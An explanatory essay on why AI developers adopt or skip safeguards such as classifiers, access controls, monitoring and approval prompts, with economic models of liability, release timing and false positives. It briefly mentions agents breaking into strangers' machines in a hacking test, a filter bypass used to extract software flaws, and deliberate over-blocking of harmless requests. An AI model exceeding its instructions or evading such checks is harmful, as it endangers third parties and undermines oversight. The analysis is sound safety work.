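# Why AI developers adopt or skip safeguards such as monitoring, access controls and safety layers

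## The safeguards, and who gains and pays

AI safeguards are measures, inside or around an AI system, for preventing harm from its use or its own behaviour. The systems discussed here are general-purpose models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text and other data. They can answer questions, write software and, when connected to tools, carry out whole tasks on a computer. A model carrying out such tasks is called an agent. Most people use hosted models, which run on machines controlled by the developer or a cloud company and are reached over the internet. The developer of a hosted model can decide who uses it, check its inputs and outputs, and keep records. Developers mostly can't do this with open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them elsewhere.

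The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over a hundred experts, found that developers differ widely in the safeguards they apply and that no combination is perfectly reliable. The differences are partly due to technical factors and partly due to economic ones, since those who pay for a safeguard are often not those who benefit from it.

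### Access controls, safety layers and monitoring

An access control limits who may use a model or one of its capabilities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one for computer security, where people use the same skills to find flaws whether they mean to repair or exploit them. Its filters may block ordinary users' requests for help with tasks such as analysing malicious software. Security professionals can apply to the *Cyber Verification Program* to have that blocking reduced. The programme has three tiers. Individuals can join only the tier for defensive work, and Anthropic and the US government together review every new organisation for the most permissive tier.

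A safety layer is a component added to a model to check requests or answers and block or redirect them if needed. Usually it is a classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts text into allowed and blocked. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with several safety layers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these layers check every request for offensive hacking, biology that could be used to make weapons as well as medicines, a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train another model. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model answers instead and the user sees a notice.

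Monitoring means recording and reviewing what users ask and what a model does, in order to detect misuse or misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a technique that summarises each interaction and then analyses an account's summaries together. This can reveal an automated influence campaign whose individual messages may look harmless. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI, working with outside experts, concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system. OpenAI therefore focused on detecting prolonged patterns of use rather than trying to block every question that might be dangerous.

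All of these work outside the model's trained parameters. Training a model to refuse is also a safeguard, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes it separately as a model-level technique. Developers generally combine the two kinds so that an attacker who gets past one safeguard will meet another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, then classifiers, then detection after the fact.

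### One request through a hosted model

Suppose a small education company has built a study app on Fable 5, and a student asks the app why one strain of a virus enters human cells more easily than another.

Access controls apply before the student types anything. Anthropic asks some customers to prove who they are. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person signing up shows a government photo ID and perhaps takes a live selfie. The education company is not in a vetted programme for biologists, so the full set of filters applies to it. The company can also choose to attach a scrambled identifier for each student to the requests it sends, which helps Anthropic trace violations more precisely.

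The safety layer's classifiers examine the student's question along with everything else the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document the student did not write can trigger one. Anthropic treats virology as a dual-use subject, and this question could well trigger the biology filter. In Anthropic's own apps, the student would then get an answer from a weaker model. But the study app reaches Fable 5 through the API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's, and there the switch to a weaker model is off until the business customer sets it up. Until then, the app receives a signal that the model has stopped, and no answer. Anthropic bills for a biology request refused in this way even if the model has produced nothing, on the ground that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters. The filter exists because of people who might build a weapon,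 but in this case an education company pays for the refused request and a student goes without an answer.

If no classifier flags the request, the model starts to reply, though its training may still lead it to decline. The classifiers can also stop an answer partway through. For some kinds of suspected misuse, such as spam, Anthropic can take the milder step of giving the model extra instructions to steer its response away from harm.

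Monitoring is the last safeguard and takes the longest. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, mainly to catch attacks spread over many requests, although some organisations have since obtained exemptions. The company can warn users or close their accounts based on what it finds. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse because it covers every sort of breach, including use from regions that Anthropic does not serve, but it does show that the company routinely bans accounts.

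Under OpenAI's process, one person's conduct can affect everyone else who uses the same app. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets errors and a warning email. If the risky requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. If the study app were built on GPT-5, one reckless student could in principle shut it down for the whole class.

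An agent needs a further checkpoint between the model's decision to act and the action itself. The agent may have to ask the user for approval, or an automated check may review the action. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor over the model's reasoning and actions. When the monitor flags a problem, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action before the task continues, but a task running through the API stops.

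### Four parties, and the effects that escape them

Safeguards affect four parties. The developer builds the model. The business customer, here the education company, buys access to it. The individual user gives it tasks. Third parties, such as people whom a pathogen would infect or the owners of servers that a hacker attacks, take no part in the exchange but may be harmed by it. One person can fill two of these roles. For example, someone who subscribes directly to Claude is both buyer and user.

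Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps somebody make intimate images of another person without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. Safeguards can also benefit people outside the transaction. A filter that blocks the image protects a person who has paid nothing for it and will probably never hear of it.

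The victim of a faked image would benefit greatly from protection and have an excellent reason to pay for it, but is not a customer and has no way of buying it. Many safeguards have more diffuse benefits. If a biology filter slightly lowers the chance of an epidemic, nearly everyone on earth gains a little, but nobody gains enough to have much reason to pay the developer for it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, so a safeguard can be worth its cost to society but not to the developer.

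However, a safeguard can also bring private co-benefits, which are gains for the developer itself. For example, Anthropic publicly justifies the distillation filter on Fable 5 by saying that others could release a copy of the model's abilities without the safeguards. But the filter also makes it harder for competitors to obtain cheaply what Anthropic spent a great deal to build, so a company with no interest in public safety would still have a reason to install it.

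The table applies these distinctions to six common safeguards, in their typical form.

| Safeguard | Who pays | Who gains | Concentrated or diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filters | The developer, in computing; users whose harmless requests the filter blocks | Possible victims of attacks; the developer, where a filter guards its own assets | Mostly diffuse |
| Cross-account monitoring | The developer, in systems and reviewers; customers, in confidentiality | Targets of fraud, hacking and influence campaigns; the developer, which can remove abusive accounts | Diffuse for the public, concentrated for the developer |
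| Identity checks | Users, in time and privacy; the developer, in running the checks | The developer, through less fraud and easier enforcement; the public, if dangerous users stay out | Largely concentrated on the developer |
| Vetted access to dangerous capabilities | Applicants, in paperwork and security duties; the developer, in reviews | Approved users; the developer, which can sell to them; people who depend on the systems that defenders repair | Concentrated for approved users and the developer, diffuse for the public |
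| Approval prompts in agents | The user, in time and attention | The user and the user's employer | Concentrated |
| Monitoring of internal use | The developer, in computing, staff and delayed work | The developer; outsiders whom a misbehaving agent could reach | Both |

An episode from June 2026 supports classing identity checks as a mainly private good. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Users regained access on 1 July. A working nationality check would presumably have let Anthropic keep serving its American customers.

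Vetted access is unusual among safeguards because the people it burdens apply for it. Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program describe their work, attest to their security controls and, with some exceptions, let Anthropic retain their data. They accept these terms to get access that the general public cannot have. At the June launch, Anthropic offered the same underlying model as two products at the same price. Fable 5 had all its filters and was available to everybody, while Mythos 5 had some of them lifted and was limited to a small group of vetted partners, who accepted more scrutiny in return. An access control can therefore replace part of a safety layer and allow some of the legitimate work that the layer would have blocked.

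When a developer uses its own models internally, it has no customer to share the burden of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own tool-using work with Astra models and alerts staff who can halt a job. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not yet meet its new safeguards, so the safeguards delayed work as well as using computing power.

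### Protecting the buyer and protecting strangers

A coding agent with access to somebody's files can delete the wrong ones. It can also wipe a production database, which holds the live records a business runs on. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, counts such accidents as one of two safety problems to solve in these agents. The other is prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. To guard against accidents, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. This safeguard takes the user's attention, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people grow tired of clicking and stop reading what they approve.

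Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for auto mode, a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study may well understate how careful people are with their own files, although the approval rate in real use suggests that they are not very careful.

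Approval prompts took up users' attention. Auto mode at first added a small charge for the classifier's computing, which Anthropic dropped on most of its subscription plans in August 2026. It had commercial reasons for doing so. Agents that don't have to stop for approval can run for hours, and among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more code changes, though they had chosen the feature and may have been more productive to begin with. Because buyers can see what this safeguard does, want it, and work faster with it, a developer needs little sense of public duty to supply it.

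According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Because dangerous and beneficial work can look alike, Anthropic set the filter to catch many requests that were very likely harmless. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, for example, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

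A biologist gains almost nothing from this filter except the same tiny share of safety that everyone gets. Customers can't see any attack it prevents, so someone choosing between two models sees only that one refuses more often.

Even so, Anthropic also gained from the biology filter. The alternative it considered was holding the model back for weeks or months while it refined the filter. Releasing the model with a broad filter instead brought in revenue sooner from programmers and analysts who never ask about viruses. This was a gain only because Anthropic was unwilling to release the model unprotected. A developer willing to do that, and under no outside pressure, could have earned the revenue without the filter.

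Safeguards for the buyer also protect other people. Wiping a production database harms both the shop that owns it and the people whose orders were in it. Auto mode blocks destructive actions within the user's own systems and actions aimed outside them. The monitor that OpenAI runs over Astra's work with tools can stop an agent from exceeding its instructions on a customer's machine or from breaking into a stranger's. Agents did break into strangers' machines during a hacking test, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring of customers' use comes "with significant compute cost". Customers have a reason to pay for it because it protects their own machines, and the same system protects strangers without charging them.

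## Why a safeguard can be worth its cost to society and not to the developer

A simple inequality shows how hard it can be for a safeguard that mainly protects strangers to justify its cost to the developer. A developer that looks only to its own returns adopts a safeguard when

*a* × *H* × *d* + *B* > *C*

Here *H* is the size of a possible harm in dollars, and *d* is how much the safeguard cuts the yearly probability of that harm. The developer bears only a share *a* of the harm, through damages, fines or lost customers. *B* is the private co-benefit and *C* is the cost to the developer, both per year. For society, *a* equals 1, since somebody bears every dollar of the harm.

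Suppose that misuse of a model has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm, and that a safeguard costing $20 million a year would lower the chance to 0.5%. The safeguard is then worth $50 million a year to society, two and a half times its cost. If the developer would bear 10% of the harm, the safeguard is worth only $5 million a year to the developer, which will skip it unless it also brings the developer more than $15 million a year in other benefits. Without those benefits, the developer would have to bear more than 40% of the harm for the safeguard to be worth more to it than it costs.

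Real decisions are harder, chiefly because nobody can measure *d* this well. Bengio and colleagues point out that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. So a developer weighing a safeguard can usually find the cost in its accounts but has to guess the benefit.

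The rule could also lead a developer to adopt a safeguard that does society more harm than good. *C* includes only the developer's own costs. If a filter wastes the time of biologists and students, this affects *C* only when they pay less or leave. Such a mistake is more likely when *B* is large.

### Why the developer's share is small

Bengio and colleagues call the mismatch between companies' incentives and the socially best level of risk reduction a market failure. In terms of the rule, this means *a* is well below 1, and several factors can lower it at once.

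A customer harmed by a model can cancel, demand a refund or sue for breach of contract, but a stranger can put pressure on the developer only through the courts or bad publicity. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models harm to outsiders using a firm that deploys capable AI and risks a security breach. If outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the total loss is 1 + *e* times the firm's own. A planner acting for society would count the total, while the firm counts only its own share, which is 1/(1 + *e*), or 10% when *e* is 9. In this model, a firm may deploy less AI than it would if breaches were impossible and still deploy more than is best for society, so a developer's visible caution is poor evidence that it is cautious enough.

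For a developer to be held liable, someone must also connect the harm to it. If a criminal designs an attack with the help of two hosted models, an open-weight model and a textbook, a court would struggle to determine which of them mattered. According to Bengio and colleagues, it remains uncertain whether existing liability law can handle such cases, because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and because full information about how companies manage risk is not public. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the extreme case, in which firms' spending on checking what their AI agents do falls towards the lowest feasible level as the price they pay for unverified failures approaches zero. In that model, a larger deployment strengthens the incentive to check because more agents mean more exposure, but only if failures cost the firm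 something.

Delay shrinks the share further. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year values a dollar of damages due in ten years at 39 cents today, and the executives who skipped the safeguard may have left by then.

Finally, a company cannot pay more than it has. If a court awarded full compensation to the victims of a $10 billion harm, a developer with $1 billion to lose would bear only 10% of it. If the harm were $100 billion, the developer would bear 1%. The safeguard in the example would then be worth $500 million a year to society, ten times as much as before, but still $5 million to the developer. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer, the prospect of a larger one gives it no further reason for care, unless the law makes somebody else, such as an insurer, liable for the rest.

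These limits multiply, so *a* can be small even when none of them is extreme. If half of the loss falls on people with a legal claim, courts trace the harm to the developer 40% of the time, and the developer can pay half of what it owes, *a* is 10%.

For small harms, *a* can be large and even exceed 1. A chatbot that insults a customer does the customer little harm but may embarrass its developer around the world. So developers will probably guard against offensive answers more readily than against rare disasters, even if the disasters would do more harm.

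In other dangerous industries, too, a safeguard can be worth its cost to society but not to the company that pays for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, says that those industries correct for this with mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a public that expects low risk, and that comparable mechanisms for AI are nascent or absent. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome over five years above 5% for all 24 risks they considered, and above 10% for five of them. These estimates are opinions about events with little precedent, and the study acknowledges that biases may inflate them, but many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable.

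### Safety as a public good

A safeguard worth $50 million a year to the public is worth, on average, about 15 cents a year to each of some 340 million Americans. The developer would have trouble charging them for it, because someone who refused to pay would be just as safe as everyone else.

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues group AI safety with a stable climate and the eradication of disease. They argue that markets may supply too little of it, partly because each actor can free-ride on safety that others pay for. A developer that runs no biology filter benefits as much as anyone from other developers' filters.

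Blomquist and colleagues note an exception from the economist Mancur Olson: an actor with a big enough stake may provide a public good alone because its own gain covers the cost. They have powerful states in mind. For a developer, this requires *a* × *H* × *d* alone to exceed *C*, which is unlikely for large harms to strangers, for the reasons given in the last few paragraphs.

Some safety measures, however, are not public goods. A developer can sell vetted access to a model's hacking abilities to some customers and refuse it to others. Work on alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developer intends, also greatly benefits the developer. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, observe that the same techniques often make a system both less dangerous and more useful, and that developers already have strong incentives to make their systems useful.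 They advise governments and charities to fund the work that reduces risk the most relative to the usefulness it adds, since companies are likely to neglect it. In other words, funders should look for safeguards with a large *H* × *d* and a small *B*.

A developer can underinvest in safety even when its own customers bear the harm from accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, so they will pay a higher fee for a safer model. The provider's safety training helps all of them, but each agency negotiates its fee separately and keeps part of the gain. Suppose that the two sides have equal bargaining power, fees are flat subscriptions, the agencies also do some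 safety training of their own, and the provider's data carry over moderately well to the agencies' tasks. The paper's formulas then imply that the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies as a group would gain by paying for more, but separate negotiations do not lead them to do so.

Tsoy's analysis, which covers lower-impact errors but not catastrophes, suggests that customers' demand for safety has a weakened effect on the developer even when the customers themselves are the victims.

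### When a single developer releases too early

Delaying release is often the most consequential safeguard. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when a developer with no rivals would release a model that might be unsafe, and whether society would want it released. Studying this case shows how much of the problem exists without competition.

In the model, a safe system earns the developer a profit and gives consumers a surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay. An unsafe system causes a disaster. The developer pays for part of the harm through liability, and everyone else bears the rest, called the external harm. The chance that the system is unsafe is *p*, and all amounts are in units of the developer's profit, so the profit is 1.

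With a single period and no chance to test, the developer expects to gain (1 − *p*) × 1 and to lose *p* × liability. It releases the system if the first is larger, that is, if

*p* < 1 / (1 + liability)

Society counts the surplus among the gains and the external harm among the losses. It therefore wants a release only if

*p* < (1 + surplus) / (1 + surplus + liability + external harm)

The two limits are equal only when external harm divided by liability equals consumer surplus divided by profit. This means the developer ignores the same proportion of the harms to other people as of the benefits to them.

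Suppose a system would earn its developer a profit of 1 and give others a surplus of 3 if it is safe, but would lead to a liability of 2 for the developer and an external harm of 28 if it is unsafe. The developer would release the system with up to a 1/3 (about 33%) chance that it is unsafe, while society would accept only 4/34 (about 12%). Society's limit is lower because the external harm is 14 times the liability, while the surplus is only 3 times the profit. The two limits would match if the developer were liable for 7.5 of the total harm of 30.

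Choi and colleagues then add a second period. The developer can either release the system at once and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsafe, or spend the first period on a test that detects some unsafe systems and never flags a safe one as unsafe. If the test detects 80% of unsafe systems and both periods count equally, the paper's formulas give the following choices for the same profit, surplus and harms.

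| Chance that the system is unsafe | Release at once | Test, and release after a clean result | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the developer | Below 38% | 38% to 71% | Above 71% |
| Best for society | Below 14% | 14% to 40% | Above 40% |

If a system has a 30% chance of being dangerous, the developer skips a good test that society would want, because testing means giving up profit for a period and most of the harm it would prevent falls on others. At 50%, the developer runs the test, then releases a system that society would rather it had abandoned. This simple model treats a system as either wholly safe or wholly unsafe. It also assumes that the developer can stop the harm by withdrawing the product, which isn't true of an open-weight release or an epidemic.

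### The dangerous valley

A partial safeguard can do harm by lowering a system's risk enough for the developer to release it, but not enough for the release to be acceptable to everyone else. Guest and colleagues describe this as a "dangerous valley" between very unsafe and very safe systems. If a system is very likely to cause a catastrophe, even a selfish developer withholds it, because the developer would suffer too much or the system would be of little use. If the system is very safe, the developer releases it and society benefits.

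In the one-period example, the valley is the range between a 12% and a 33% chance that the system is unsafe, where the developer expects to gain from releasing it but society expects to lose. At a 40% chance, the developer would expect to lose and so does not release the system. If a safeguard halves the chance to 20%, the developer expects to gain 0.4 and releases it, while society expects to lose 2.8. A second safeguard that cut the chance to 10% would turn society's expected loss into a gain of 0.6, but would raise the developer's expected gain by only 0.3, to 0.7. If the second safeguard costs the developer more than 0.3, the developer will skip it and release the system with a 20% chance of being unsafe.

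The argument that a weak safeguard can be worse than none applies only when the safeguard changes the developer's decision to release. If the developer would have released the system anyway, any reduction in risk is a benefit. The argument may apply to Anthropic's biology filter on Fable 5, since the company would otherwise have delayed the release. The filter's breadth suggests that Anthropic tried to go straight to a safeguard strong enough to make release worthwhile for society, though whether it succeeded depends on how much risk was left.

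Guest and colleagues assume that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately. A developer that overrates its safeguards can enter the valley without knowing it. They add that the same reasoning applies to the decision to start or continue training a powerful model, and that regulators and others who influence a release can make the same mistake.

### Would developers not suffer too?

An obvious objection is that a model that might kill a great many people might also kill its developers and their families, so a well-informed developer would seem to have every reason to be careful. On this view, AI is no worse than other technologies with side effects, and people will be less willing to build it as it becomes more dangerous.

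The objection is right that the developer bears some of the loss, but the amount depends on the size of the harm. Suppose 5,000 people own and run a developer, and the $10 billion harm in the first example falls evenly on all Americans. Together, those 5,000 people would lose about $147,000. Cutting the yearly chance of the harm by half a percentage point would then be worth about $735 a year to them, while the safeguard costs $20 million. For fraud, hacking and most other harms short of a global disaster, sharing the risk gives the developer almost no reason to act.

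Developers have the strongest self-interested reason to adopt safeguards against extinction, since no one would escape it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the figure of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they weigh safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. A safeguard that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 per person, or $50 million to the 5,000 people behind the developer and $3.4 trillion to all Americans. If the safeguard cost $20 million, those 5,000 people would want it for their own sake. If it cost $1 billion, they would not, even though it would be worth 3,400 times its cost to the country.

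The prospect of sharing in a catastrophe can give a developer enough reason to adopt a cheap safeguard against an enormous risk, but not an expensive one. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP every year to reduce the risk of catastrophe is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions are mainly cases in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. This reasoning is entirely selfish, but it applies to a whole society, in which everyone pays and everyone's payment protects everyone else. A single developer would pay the full cost of its own safeguard and receive a tiny part of the benefit.

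AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a person who must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet or cancel the project. The person thinks there is a 1% chance that this model will doom humanity, and cares a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their own career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than a tenth of their career. Canceling the project would badly hurt their career, so a person with quite ordinary values deploys the model. The dangers may also be decades away, and people commonly give less weight to strangers in the future than to themselves now.

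The choice therefore depends on how bad the decision-maker thinks doom would be compared with how good success would be. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates when someone would choose not to build a superintelligent AI, provided that the other side holds off too. A 10% chance of doom is enough to stop them if doom is 9 times as bad as success is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The formula is the same as the one for the developer's release limit above, with the personal harm from doom in place of liability. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. At 10%, they would hold off if they thought doom was at least 9 times as bad as success is good.

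It is hard to know whether they do see it this way. One reader of the essay replied that, for an individual, getting such a system early could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which makes the prize very large. The essay's condition also assumes that nobody else will build the system. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a developer has a rival, a disaster that would ruin both no longer affects the decision about when to deploy.

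Ignorance is surely part of the danger. Some people who press the objection would say it is the main part, because developers cannot foresee what a widely used system will do and so can make mistakes without any bad incentive. But a developer can often reduce its ignorance by paying for tests, and the table above shows that for risks from 14% to 38%, testing is in society's interest but not the developer's.

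### The benefits nobody pays for

A better objection is that developers also capture only part of the benefit of AI. A student may learn a subject, or a patient may get a better diagnosis, for far less than it is worth to them. If a developer ignores those gains as well as the harms, it might release too little, and pressure for more safeguards could make things worse.

Under the release condition of Choi and colleagues, a developer can also be more cautious than society would want. With the same profit of 1, consumer surplus of 3 and liability of 2, but an external harm of 4 instead of 28, society would accept up to a 40% chance that the system is unsafe, while the developer would accept only 33%. The two limits are equal when the external harm is 6, and above that the developer accepts too much risk. At an external harm of 28, consumers would have to gain 14 times the developer's profit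 for the limits to match.

This makes the objection a serious one for ordinary harms, where liability covers a fair part of the damage. The objection weakens as the harm grows, because liability stops rising once the developer has nothing left to pay with, while external harm can keep rising and consumer surplus from the product does not rise with it.

Unpaid benefits also do little to correct the decision to invest in a safeguard, even when they make the release decision come out right. In the main example, the developer and society agree on when to release if the developer's liability is raised to 7.5. At that liability, a safeguard that lowers the chance of danger by one percentage point without making the system less useful is worth 0.085 to the developer, which becomes more likely to earn its profit and less likely to pay damages. It is worth 0.34 to society, four times as much, because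 it also makes the consumers' surplus more likely and the external harm less likely. If the safeguard costs 0.2, the developer leaves it out even though society would gain from it. The unpaid benefits count against a safeguard only if it destroys some of the surplus, for instance by blocking harmless requests.

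## What safety layers cost in computing, false alarms and delay

The developer's cost *C* was a single number in the rule for adopting a safeguard. For a safety layer, it includes the computing needed to check every request, the business lost when the layer blocks harmless requests, and the revenue lost while the developer builds and tests the layer. Only the computing is easy to measure. Nearly all the detailed public figures come from Anthropic and describe its own systems.

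### Computing

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the design behind the company's current filters. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules for what content to allow and block. It might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to generate many artificial requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these and, to limit false positives, on a set of harmless requests from a contractor.

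The 2025 version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. None of the 183 people who tried to break an early prototype fully succeeded in more than 3,000 hours, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

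Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's next version. They first built a classifier that checks each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This classifier was harder to fool but used 50% more computing than the older design. To reduce that, they added a first classifier that needs less computing, checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones.

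Suppose the lighter check uses 1 unit of computing per exchange and the thorough check uses 3, about the ratio in their system. Running the thorough check on 1,000 exchanges uses 3,000 units. Running the lighter check on all of them and the thorough check on the most suspicious 10% uses 1,000 + 300 = 1,300 units. The lighter check can be fairly crude, because an exchange it wrongly flags goes to the thorough check instead of being refused. The developer can therefore set it to flag anything faintly suspicious.

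In this arrangement the lighter check accounts for 77% of the computation, so the researchers looked for a way to run it with very little. As a model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. It adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations for each token, or piece of a word, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

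With a probe as the first check, about 5.5% of exchanges went on to the thorough check. In the example, this reduces computing to about 165 units, an eighth of the amount needed with the lightweight classifier. Newer models and better engineering reduced it further. Altogether, the new system used about a fortieth of the computing needed to run the original thorough check on every exchange.

The headline figures for the two versions have different baselines.

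| | 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% more than the same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) without classifiers | About 1% more, if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0 |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers, in a sample of 5,000 conversations | 0.05% of all requests, in a month-long trial on the traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, which probably overstates the change. The 2025 figure amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs directly, the older one refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the fall to 0.05% was about a third. The saving in computing is better supported, because in the same comparison the new system used 3.5% as much as the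 older one, which is consistent with a fall from 23.7% to about 1%.

If a developer spent $1 billion a year on running a model, the 2025 version would add $237 million and the 2026 version about $10 million. The safeguard in the main example was worth $50 million a year to society and $5 million to the developer. Its value to society would exceed the 2026 cost but not the 2025 cost. Even at the 2026 cost, the developer would need about $5 million a year in other private benefits to break even.

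Anthropic uses the probe-first design commercially on Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. OpenAI also has a two-tier filter. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fast classifier first checks whether an exchange concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more computing, examines only the exchanges that do. There seems to be no public figure for how much computing OpenAI's filter uses to compare with Anthropic's.

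### Why most flags are false

If harmful requests are rare enough, even an accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose that people send a model 10 million requests a day and that one in a million comes from somebody trying to make a weapon. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. (Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.05% of all requests, but this is almost the same thing when nearly all requests are harmless.)

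On an average day, the classifier flags 5,000 harmless requests and 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones, so about one flag in 530 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

The result depends heavily on how common the harm is. If one request in a thousand were harmful, as might be true of spam, the same classifier would flag 9,500 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be correct. A developer could then act on a single spam flag with some confidence. But if it closed every account flagged by its weapons filter, it would punish more than 500 innocent people for each guilty one. Waiting for repeated flags helps less than one might expect, because a virologist doing ordinary work may set off the filter every day.

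For the average user, a false positive rate of 0.05% is hardly noticeable. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would have one blocked about every 100 days. But false positives are concentrated among people whose work resembles the harm the filter is designed to detect.

### The safety margin

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses how high the score must be for the system to block the exchange. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin.

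In computer security, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk work that professionals and criminals both do, such as breaking into a system to test it
- low-risk work that tends to help defenders, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find
- benign work, such as debugging or installing security updates

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two groups of requests. The classifiers also block a large fraction of the third group, which overlaps considerably with the safety margin, and they sometimes block requests from the fourth.

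The margin also limits the damage when somebody gets around a filter. According to Anthropic, many such tricks work only slightly, so they unlock requests inside the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic says the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 was of this kind. Amazon researchers had used it to get the model to identify software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws.

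Blocking a request that is probably harmless makes sense if the chance of harm, multiplied by the damage, is greater than the cost of a needless refusal. Suppose that a needless refusal costs the user 50 cents' worth of time, and that a harmful request that gets through does $1 million of damage on average. For society as a whole, it would then be worth blocking any request with more than about a one in 2 million chance of being harmful. In the weapons example, the filter makes about 526 needless refusals for each harmful request it catches. Those refusals cost $263 in all, so the filter is worth having if they prevent $1 million of damage, even though nearly all of its refusals are mistakes.

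The developer, though, bears only part of the damage and part of the losses from refusals. If it bears the same share of each, say 10%, it will choose the setting that is best for society. If customers leave readily when the model refuses, the developer bears a larger share of the losses from refusals than of the damage, and will make the margin too narrow. It may make the margin too wide if customers have nowhere else to go.

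### Fable 5 and its users

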